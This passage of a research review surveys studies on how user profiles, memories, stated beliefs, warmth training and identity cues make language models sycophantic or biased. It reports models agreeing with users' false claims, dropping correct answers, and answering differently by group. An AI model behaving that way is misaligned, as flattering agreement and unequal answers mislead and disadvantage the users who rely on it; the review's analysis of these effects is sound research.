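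In a further check, GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how much each fictional user would prefer validation to directness. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a model was open with the user by about 1.8. The models seem to have adjusted to the particular person described. This may be ordinary politeness if openness here is mostly a matter of wording.

The exam control is easier to interpret because its questions have correct answers. When the user claimed to believe strongly in a randomly chosen wrong answer, accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a user description as well, the losses were 15 and 16 points. Adding the description did not significantly change how often models agreed with the wrong answer for eight of the nine models in philosophy or seven of the nine in law. The one significant change that Kelley and Riedl describe is a fall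 from 67.8% to 57.2% for Mistral Small.

A random description of the user added almost nothing to the effect of the user's stated belief. Because the descriptions were random, the control can't show what happens when a profile fits the user's mistaken belief. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for the hedging that changed most in the other tasks.

### Models trained to be warm

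Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth that comes from training. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

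The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for model and task, the average rise was 7.4 points. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

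The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the worse cases. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists each model's accuracy averaged over the four sets. On plain questions, warmth training lowered Mistral-Small's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 4, and barely changed Llama-8B's.

When the user expressed sadness before the question, with a statement such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately," the average gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. The effect differed between models. In the earlier version's figures, the gap grew from 10 to 21 points for Qwen-32B and from under 1 to 13 for Llama-8B, but it shrank from 15 to 9 for Mistral-Small and from 4 to 2 for GPT-4o.

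Ibrahim and colleagues have good evidence that warmth, rather than training in general, caused the higher error rates. When they trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

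None of this is evidence of prompt injection, because the warmth came from changing the models' weights through training, which an attacker can't do by planting text in a document. The warmth was present in every conversation, whatever the prompt contained.

The researchers also tried to produce warmth with a system prompt that told the model to write as if it were the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The prompt described a relationship, but it also contained many instructions about style. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4 points on plain questions, hardly changed when the user stated a wrong belief, and fell by nearly 4 when that user was also sad.

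### Stated ties

Few controlled tests have examined the effect of a stated relationship. The most useful figures come from Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study, where in some conditions the user expressed closeness to the model before asking a factual question. One version began "I value our connection" and added that the model was the first one the user would think to ask. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell or rose when the user added such a statement.

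| Model | Original model, plain question | Original model, user states a wrong belief | Warm model, user states a wrong belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | −0.2 | −1.8 | −4.9 |
| Llama-70B | +0.5 | −4.2 | −7.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −1.8 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.0 | −2.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Mean | −0.9 | −2.2 | −4.7 |

Statements of closeness made little difference to the original models on plain questions. Each score rests on at most 1,625 questions and has a standard error of about one point, so most of these changes could be due to chance. When the user was wrong, all five models did worse after a statement of closeness, and the loss was about twice as large in the warm models. The scores leave out refusals, except on the conspiracy questions, where a refusal counted as correct, so most of the lost accuracy comes from wrong answers.

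But closeness may not cause the whole loss. When a mistaken user said she was in a great mood, the original models lost an average of 1.6 points, not much less than the 2.2 points lost after a statement of closeness. Any friendly opening might have a similar effect.

A stated relationship has a much larger effect when it includes an instruction. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined whether one model defers to another. In a pilot study, describing the partner as someone with a PhD and 18 years of experience had little effect. In the full experiment, the prompt named a junior and a senior partner and stated whose judgment took precedence. This produced a 35% asymmetry between them when both were the same model. The paper concludes that models respond mainly to instructions and much less to social signals. The two results come from separate experiments, so other differences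 between them may have contributed. If the conclusion holds, "I am your supervisor" would have less effect than "your supervisor's view is final", which a filter that looks for commands is more likely to catch.

Other studies concern the person being judged. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the same Reddit posts either as a third party's account or as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the post was presented as the user's own. When the prompt also included the user's emotional state, the models often became noncommittal instead of openly agreeing. Their verdicts changed even though their only tie to the user was the conversation.

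*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies the relationship between two other people, someone who witnesses wrongdoing and the offender. The prompts change how close the two are and how serious the offence is, and the model answers a yes-or-no question about the case. Closeness is arguably relevant to that decision, because many people think loyalty to a brother matters, so a changed answer needn't be an error. In *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), the type of friendship stated in the prompt strongly affected the comments a model wrote on people's posts. This isn't an error either, because a friend's comment ought to differ from a stranger's.

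A loan decision would be a better test, because the lender's rule doesn't allow loyalty as a reason to approve a loan. The prompt could describe the applicant as a stranger, the loan officer's sister, the user's employer or an old friend of the model, while keeping income and debts the same. No published study appears to use this design.

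## Sycophancy and the user's beliefs

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or resistance, so counting how often a model agrees doesn't measure it. If the loan applicant says that her debt payments would be 35% of her take-home pay and that she therefore meets the lender's rule, the model should agree. If she says that $1,400 is more than 36% of $4,000 and asks the model to confirm that she fails, agreeing is sycophantic, because $1,400 is 35% of $4,000.

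### When agreement is warranted

The position paper *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions.

1. User cue: the user states or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of herself.
2. Alignment shift: the reply moves towards that cue, either openly or by proceeding as if a false premise were true.
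3. Normative degradation: the shift costs the reply some of its epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction or overstating how certain something is.

Suppose the applicant says she is afraid she won't qualify, and the model replies that the worry is understandable but that 35% is within the limit. The reply responds to her feelings without losing accuracy, so it fails the third condition. This condition is the most important part of the rule and the hardest to judge. Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on 48 items, and they call the results preliminary evidence.

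The second condition is hard to judge from a single reply, because "shift" suggests a comparison with what the model would have said without the cue. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it whether or not the user mentions it first. Distinguishing this ignorance from sycophancy requires a counterfactual pair, meaning replies to the same prompt with and without the cue.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic grader on a similar idea. The grader first classifies the user's claim, with labels such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and unverifiable. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement only when the reply fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Attacking a valid claim is also a mistake,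 but the grader doesn't count it as inappropriate agreement.

The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 replies and matched expert judgments on 93% of 99 others. Three of the paper's authors labelled the first set and discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so independent readers might agree with the grader less often.

The two definitions can classify the same response differently. Suppose a model changes its answer to match the user's view, and the user happens to be right. The Meta grader would not flag this, but Li and colleagues don't require a factual error, so they could still call it sycophancy because the model stopped judging independently.

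Ignoring validity can also mislead people about where sycophancy comes from. Companies train models partly on human preference data, in which people compare replies and choose the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three such datasets and found that people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

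In the first two datasets, the difference was about 14 points when the user's factual claim was valid. A good reply would agree with a valid claim, so this preference does not necessarily show a taste for flattery. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

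### Errors that follow the user's view

A description of the user can cause mistakes that aren't sycophantic. The swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft got no answer, but he held no view for the model to agree with. Sycophantic errors match the user's view, while distraction can lead to any wrong answer or to no answer at all.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by asking factual questions with and without a natural-sounding memory about the user that points to a wrong answer. In one example, the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models. The last row gives the remainder, assuming both published rates are shares of all questions.

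| Answer | No memory | Misleading memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 56.1% | 40.2% |
| Wrong, as in the memory | 24.3% | 52.3% |
| Wrong in some other way | 19.6% | 7.5% |

Other wrong answers fell by more than half, when they should have become more common if the memory had merely confused the model. The model switched to the memory's wrong answer both on questions it had answered correctly and on questions it had gotten wrong in other ways. The first column shows that the model gave the memory's wrong answer to about a quarter of the questions before anyone had suggested it, so counting every answer that matches the memory would have overstated the memory's effect by that amount.

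In an even more direct test, Wang and colleagues rewrote user profiles to reverse which of two options the user preferred. The model's reply switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases, which would be unexpected if the profiles only distracted the model.

### User profiles and inappropriate agreement

The Meta study also has the best-controlled experiment on user profiles. Its test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages, each written to draw inappropriate agreement from a model when sent by a particular user, one of 953 synthetic personas from a public collection. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's beliefs about herself, her work, and the nature of AI. They also vary in how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement.

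Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the messages on 14 models under 13 conditions. The baseline was the message alone. The other conditions added a one-paragraph user profile in the system prompt, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. A matched profile described the persona the message was written for, and a mismatched one described somebody else. The researchers fixed all the added text in advance, and each model wrote only the final reply, so every model received the same input.

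| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matched profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Persona conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile | little change |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The average baseline rate of inappropriate agreement was about 22%, and a matched profile raised it by roughly a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Baselines ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some of the Claude models started near zero, so even a small rise in percentage points can be a large proportional increase for them.

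The grader's mistakes probably don't explain the result. If it misjudges the same share of replies with and without a profile, its errors make the measured difference smaller than the real one. They could create a false difference only if the grader were harsher on replies that mention the profile.

The mismatched profile tests whether any paragraph about a user makes a model more agreeable. It had almost no effect, so the content of the profile must matter. The technical conversation, a fixed series of questions and answers in mathematics, science and coding, tests whether a long prompt weakens the model's judgment. It slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so length can't explain the increases. Placing either kind of conversation between the profile and the message cut the profile's effect by at least half. The profile may matter less when it is further from the question, and a persona's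 conversation may already contain much of the same information.

Neither control is perfect. Each message was written for one persona, so a mismatched profile can contradict it. If the profile describes an accountant but the message comes from a nurse, the model may become more cautious, which could hide a general tendency to agree with anyone who has a profile. A profile of a different nurse would be a better control.

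A matched profile may also make some claims more believable. The researchers labelled each claim's validity before adding any profile, so the labels don't account for this. If a user says that her colleagues undervalue her, and the profile describes years of unpaid extra work, a model has some reason to accept a claim that it should question without the profile. This can't apply to plainly false claims, but part of the 6.97 points may be reasonable.

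The results for conversations are harder to interpret. A conversation with a different persona raised inappropriate agreement, although a different persona's profile did not. Knowledge of the user's opinions can't explain the increase. The model may be continuing the friendly, personal tone of the conversation and repeating any agreeable replies in it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

How the user wrote the message mattered more than the profile. Without any added text, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those in which she seemed open to it. The two groups contained different messages, so this comparison is less controlled than the one for profiles. The profile's effect was nearly the same on high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.94 points). If models became more careful when a mistake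 would harm the user more, the effect should have been smaller on high-stakes messages.

These figures don't estimate how often models mislead real users, because people don't usually write messages designed to draw out flattery, and real memories are patchier than a paragraph about a fictional person. The labels for persuasion tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, are also too imprecise to show which tactic works best. Two other models agreed that the intended tactic was the dominant one in only 23.3% of a sample of messages.

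### Real conversation histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then put each student's history, or a memory profile extracted from it, before new questions.

One set of questions described ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, in all of which readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each question ended by asking whether the user had been wrong. GPT-4o labeled a reply sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on the user's part. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

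| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The changes that the paper reports as percentages are percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's +45 means a rise from 30% to about 75%. These estimates come from a regression that lets the effect differ by gender and politics, so strictly they describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberal. The effect did not differ significantly for the other participants.

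A short memory profile had a far larger effect on sycophancy than the full history in three of the five models. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

Adding conversations that had nothing to do with the user also produced some of the increase, raising the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In the Meta experiment, by contrast, a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The increase from unrelated conversations may partly come from the measure, which counts a reply as sycophantic if it fails to mention the user's fault. A model that has lost track of the question can therefore also be counted as sycophantic. Llama 4 Scout had trouble with long prompts, producing gibberish with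 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the real ones. The researchers excluded these gibberish replies.

The second set of questions asked for one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how closely each reply matched their own political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding their history made no significant difference overall, but it did when the model described their politics accurately. The students rated that description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each additional point of accuracy was associated with a rise in the match of 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Gender and being liberal had no significant association with either kind of sycophancy.

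This suggests that a model needs to know what the user thinks, not just what sort of person she is, but a sample of 38 people could easily miss a moderate effect of gender. The same students also supplied both ratings, so a generous rater would tend to call the model's description accurate and the policy congenial. The published regression doesn't appear to adjust for how such raters scored replies written without their history.

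It is also doubtful that these policy replies were sycophantic. A model asked for one climate policy says nothing false by picking one the user likes. Under the three-condition rule, such a reply shows a cue and a shift, but it shows a loss of epistemic integrity only if it hides the policy's drawbacks or presents it as the obvious choice.

### Profiles, memories and stated preferences

PRISK, the framework Wang and colleagues used when they found small losses of accuracy, also measures sycophancy. Its sycophancy questions included disputes in which the user was at fault and topics on which the profile recorded a preference. Another language model again scored each reply from 0 to 100, and here a lower score means the reply drifted further towards the user's view. The six human checkers agreed with about 85% of a sample of these scores.

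Averaged over 13 models, the score was about 87 with no information about the user, 67 with retrieved memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. The paper reports an average degradation of 61.7%, but this is the drop in points from 87 to 25. The relative drop is about 71%. The paper's text also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 55.1 to 0.9, but in the results table those scores belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Flash dropped from 99.8 to 59.5.

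The scores need to be interpreted with care even when the labels are right. The judge compares each reply with a general one, so a reply written without a profile should score close to 100 almost by construction, and most models' replies do. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models score only 49 to 55 without a profile. Something else in their replies must be lowering the scores, perhaps agreement with the question itself, and it isn't clear how much this also affects the other scores.

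A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong, because a reply can shift towards a user's taste while every statement in it remains true. The reversal test described earlier is better evidence because it depends on the direction of the shift, not on the score the judge gives.

In another test, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 queries that had already produced sycophantic replies and tried each with 20 different sets of user information. 57.8% of the queries produced sycophantic replies with at least three quarters of the sets, and only 5.5% did so with a quarter or fewer. Whether a reply was sycophantic seems to have depended much more on the question than on the user's particular identity.

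### How memory keeps the misconception and loses the correction

Stored memory can cause the same error long after the user last mentioned the subject. Suppose a user tells an assistant that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. A memory system then saves a short note, such as "User believes antibiotics cure colds". Weeks later she asks what to take for a cold. The system retrieves the note and puts it before her question, so the prompt contains her mistake but not the assistant's explanation.

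*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MIST, which uses 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas from existing test sets. For each one, a language model invented a misconception or a moral norm that would lead to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user expressed that belief. The tested model answered the original question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

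Their main measure avoids confusing sycophancy with ignorance, because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly on its own:

sycophancy = answers that switch to the user's wrong option / answers that were correct at first

A second measure, abandonment, counts switches to any wrong answer. The table gives both for GPT-5.2, as percentages.

| Context | Science: sycophancy | Science: abandonment | Moral: sycophancy | Moral: abandonment |
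| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (repeat run) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole conversation | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Mem0 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| MemOS | 2.6 | 4.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Zep | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

On the science questions, 60% to 71% of the switches with memory went to the user's option. Chance would give about a third, since there are three wrong options. The moral dilemmas have only two options, so the match between the two columns isn't evidence that the model followed the user. Better evidence comes from conversations in which the user was right, where the model also followed the user. With Mem0 and MemOS, memory moved 87% of initially wrong moral answers to the correct option.

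Other models showed the same pattern. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's view 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. Kimi K2.5 did so 69.8% of the time with Mem0. Mem0's notes added an average of only 47 tokens to each moral question, so an overloaded prompt can't be the cause.

Bensal and colleagues changed the course of the earlier conversation to find out what the memory systems lose. The table shows sycophancy on the moral dilemmas.

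| Earlier conversation | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant supports the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant pushes back | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant pushes back and the user gives way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The assistant's objection cut sycophancy by two thirds when the whole conversation was in the prompt, but made almost no difference with Mem0. This would be expected if Mem0 saves what the user said and discards the assistant's reply. All three systems recorded the change when the user herself took back the claim.

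A lost correction is only part of the explanation. In the top row there was no correction to lose, yet Mem0 and MemOS still produced nearly three times as much sycophancy as the full conversation. How the prompt frames the information also matters. The rate was 12.6% when the prompt included the whole conversation with minimal framing, 21.4% when it labelled the same conversation as memories, and 27.7% when it included extracted notes with minimal framing. Calling something a memory may lead a model to treat it as a fact about what the user wants.

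That isn't always a mistake on moral questions. A model that treats a stored norm as a request to answer by the user's own standards is arguably using memory as intended. But the dilemmas come from a collection that left out controversial norms, so most people would agree that the answers Bensal and colleagues count as wrong are wrong.

The main results of Xiang and colleagues suggest that keeping the whole conversation is not always safer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of their factual questions correctly with no history, 61.7% with the full dialogue, and 56.3% to 63.4% with seven memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken memory rose from 18.7% with no history to 32.7% with the full dialogue and to between 32% and 43% with the memory systems. In the dialogues, the user's belief comes up in ordinary conversation. If the assistant seldom corrects it there, the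 full record contains little that a short note would leave out.

In this benchmark, 61% to 62% of errors with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant information. In one task, the history contained both a preference and objective evidence against it, such as a favourite laptop and the specifications of a better one. Given the full dialogue, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the preference over the evidence 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 40.3% of the time.

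### Tests built from items that models fail

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories about a user, followed by a neutral question, and scored whether the memories distorted the reply. On the 200 items about sycophancy, the median model failed 97% of the time, one of the highest failure rates in this research.

This failure rate is high largely because of how the researchers built the test. A search program generated pairs of memories and questions, tried them on three models, and kept developing the pairs that caused the worst replies. The researchers then ran the best candidates on three other models and removed those that worked only on weak models. People checked that the remaining items were realistic. Because the items were selected for making models fail, the failure rate is weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary questions.

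The 97% does show that these failures carry over from the models used in the search to many others. If each item had exploited a quirk of one model, most of the 18 models would have passed. Differences between models on the same items are also meaningful, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate.

Selection affects the other benchmarks less. Xiang and colleagues kept only items in which the memory clearly pointed to a wrong answer, and every SycoDrift message was meant to elicit agreement. Bensal and colleagues didn't search for questions that models get wrong, but each of their questions came with a misconception written for it. None of the four benchmarks can be used to estimate what share of ordinary conversations goes wrong.

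### Why some factual tests find almost nothing

Several experiments found that a user description had little effect on factual accuracy, while others found losses of 16 or even 45 points. The results mostly differ according to whether the added text states or implies a belief about the answer.

| Text added | Belief about the answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-attribute profile before school mathematics and general knowledge (Wang and colleagues) | None | Accuracy down by at most 4.3% |
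| Neutral details before finance questions (Zhao and colleagues) | None | About 1 point lower on FinanceBench |
| Random profile, added to a user's wrong exam answer (Kelley and Riedl) | None beyond the stated answer | About 1 point lower |
| User's wrong exam answer (Kelley and Riedl) | Stated | 14 to 15 points lower |
| Mistaken memory before a factual question (Xiang and colleagues) | Stated | 16 points lower for the worst-affected model |
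| Preference that conflicts with the correct figure (Zhao and colleagues) | Implied | 45 points lower on FinanceBench |

In the Meta experiment's controls, a profile of the wrong person had little effect. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that a student's history changed the political slant of a reply only when the model could work out what the student believed.

Unrelated descriptions made every model tested less accurate on medical research questions, even though the users had stated no view on the answer. In the cases that Akpinar and colleagues examined, the models mostly claimed not to know or refused to answer. Since these responses did not move towards a user's view, the loss of accuracy needs an explanation other than sycophancy.

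An implied belief isn't enough to change a model's answer either. In MIST, the user's misconception about science pointed to a particular wrong option, but GPT-5.2 switched to it no more than 3.7% of the time, probably because the measure includes only questions the model could already answer. When the model was wrong at first and the user was right, it changed 38% to 43% of its science answers to the correct one. The same kind of information about the user had perhaps ten times as much effect when the model had no good answer of its own.

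That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. True claims are easier to support than false ones, and a model that got a question wrong is more likely to change its answer on a second attempt anyway. Still, the difference would explain why the user's beliefs had so much more effect on moral dilemmas, where a model can't check the answer by calculation, and on financial questions, where more than one method may seem reasonable. No study has varied both the user's belief and the model's certainty on the same questions.

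If this account is right, whether a description is risky depends on the question it accompanies. "I am a retired teacher" suggests what the user would like to hear if the question is whether smaller classes improve exam results, but not if it is whether $1,400 is less than 36% of $4,000.

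## Identity-based bias

Identity-based bias is a difference in a model's answers or decisions that depends on the social group named in the prompt and that the task doesn't justify. For example, a user might mention only that she is Muslim, or that she left school at sixteen. If the model then gives her a different answer from other users, it may be reacting to the group, since she hasn't expressed an opinion for it to agree with.

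### Whose identity the prompt names

The same group can appear in three positions in a prompt. Bias would look different in each position in the loan example, where payments of 35% are within the 36% limit.

| Prompt | Whose identity | Example of bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are a Muslim loan officer." | The role the model plays | The model makes more arithmetic errors than as a Christian officer |
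| "I am a Muslim woman. Does this application qualify?" | The user | She gets a vaguer or less accurate answer than other users |
| "The applicant is a Muslim woman." | The person being judged | The model refuses a loan it would grant to someone else |

The early experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues belong in the first row, where a biased role affects everyone who uses the product. In the second row, the user is harmed and can't see what answer anyone else got. In the third, the harm falls on someone who may never learn that a model was involved.

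A loss of accuracy that is equal for every group isn't bias, and bias can occur with no loss on average.

### Advantaged and disadvantaged users

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, found both patterns in real models. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 profiles from Persona Hub, changing demographics, family background, social connections and assets. One advantaged user is a white man with an endowed chair in history at an Ivy League university. His disadvantaged counterpart is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay library fees. The researchers put the profile in the system prompt, as a memory feature might.

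Fang and colleagues then gave the models the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which asks what someone in a short story is most likely to feel. In one question, Kevin receives an unexpected promotion, and the official answer is joy, not pride or relief. The stories aren't about the user, so her circumstances shouldn't affect the answers. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently.

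The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 15 models. The gap is the advantaged score minus the disadvantaged one.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Average shift | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 | −12.2 | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 | −2.2 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 | −5.8 | +5.0 |
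| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 | −21.3 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 | −15.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 | −5.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 | −1.5 | −6.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 | +6.1 | +0.4 |

Llama 3.2 90B lost about 21 points, but the loss was nearly the same for advantaged and disadvantaged users. Qwen2.5 7B's average hardly changed, but it had the largest gap between the two groups, and it did better for disadvantaged users. All the gaps in the table except GPT-OSS 20B's are statistically significant, and none of the seven models outside the table had a significant gap. So six of the 15 models favoured advantaged users, one favoured disadvantaged users, and eight showed no clear difference.

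Text that doesn't describe a person can also cause a general drop in scores. When Fang and colleagues put unrelated material from a long-document test before each question, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 64% to 41%.

The test has only 33 questions, so each is worth about 3 points, which means Claude 3.7 Sonnet made less than one extra mistake per disadvantaged profile. The significance tests seem to treat the profiles as the sample and the questions as fixed, because they count Phi-4-mini's fall of half a point, about a sixth of a question, as significant. If so, significant results show that more profiles of the same kind would probably give the same result on these questions, but not that the gap would appear on a new set of questions.

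Removing the nine disputed questions reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap from 4.8 points to 1.3, judging by appendix scores that fit the full 42-question test. DeepSeek-R1's gap is slightly smaller on the full test, so the disputed questions don't explain its gap.

The paired profiles differ in wealth, race, gender and much else, so comparing them can't isolate which attribute matters. Fang and colleagues therefore built 81 simpler profiles from every combination of three ages, three genders, three religions and three races. The direction of the bias depended on the model. Mistral Large was about 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users, while a small DeepSeek model was about 3 points more accurate for Muslim users, a difference just short of significance. Users over 65 did better than middle-aged users with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, but worse with the small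 DeepSeek model.

Many of these effects are less certain than the published "95%" intervals suggest. Those intervals extend only about 1.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which makes them roughly 80% intervals. Nine of the 22 effects listed for emotional understanding have p-values above 0.05.

Fang and colleagues turned a second test into requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation, and scored each model's choice among four reactions against an expert ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, chose worse advice for women than for men, with a coefficient of −0.102. The paper describes the scoring in two ways, so this could mean 10 percentage points or a tenth of a point on the test's four-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 chose slightly better advice for women.

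Single statements about income, education or disability made no significant difference in the three models tested, including Llama 4 Maverick, which had a 5-point gap between the full profiles. Hardship may affect a model only when a profile describes it at length, or ten profiles per category may have been too few to detect a small effect.

### One identity, six cues

Most studies convey an identity to the model in only one way. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. Four of the cues gave either a name or an explicit statement, such as "I am [identity]", in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations that never stated the identity, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model imitating one.

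The study examined gender, age, and race or ethnicity separately. Seven models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o mini families answered 1,666 questions, producing more than 10 million responses. The questions were divided into eight tasks. Five covered health, legal advice, government benefits, politics and salaries. The other three asked models to judge medical claims, decide who was at fault in Reddit disputes, and write about political issues. With three attributes and eight tasks, there were 24 comparisons for each cue.

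A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one of the 24 comparisons, conversations by real people in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. The amount of bias a study finds in these models therefore depends heavily on how it indicates identity.

The cues also disagreed about which groups differ. In only two of the nine comparisons where real conversations made a difference did any other cue reproduce the same differences between groups. On the Reddit disputes and the political writing, conversation histories often gave lower scores for white users than for Black users, and explicit statements reversed this. (A higher score means better accuracy on the disputes, but a more negative stance in the writing.)

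Yet scores under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These figures are compatible because the scores depend mostly on the question. A model recommends a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier under any cue, so the correlation is high even if the small differences between groups change direction from one cue to another.

Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic source of identity cues and warn that tests using explicit statements may overestimate the effect in practice. A model may take "I am 27" as a request to use that fact. The warning applies less to assistants with stored memory, for which explicit statements may be the realistic test.

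In the tests with real conversations, only five conversations represented each group, and the researchers didn't control their subject matter. If two of the five were heated arguments about religion, the model's later answers could differ for that reason. The significance tests treat every response as independent, so a very large number of responses can make the peculiarities of five conversations look like a property of the group. The tests with names could miss differences in how the model treats non-binary users, because a unisex name doesn't indicate that someone is non-binary. A null result for those names is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

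A claim that a model treats men and women differently needs to specify which cue conveyed the user's gender. Weeber and colleagues recommend testing several cues before making such a claim. They also cite a parallel study by Tonneau and colleagues, in which dialect and explicit statements had stronger effects than names or past conversations.

### Users with little schooling or limited English

Dialect is one factor in the strongest published case of unequal answers, a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Its latest version is from March 2026, but the models tested are still GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The Claude results show that two traits together can have an effect that neither has alone.

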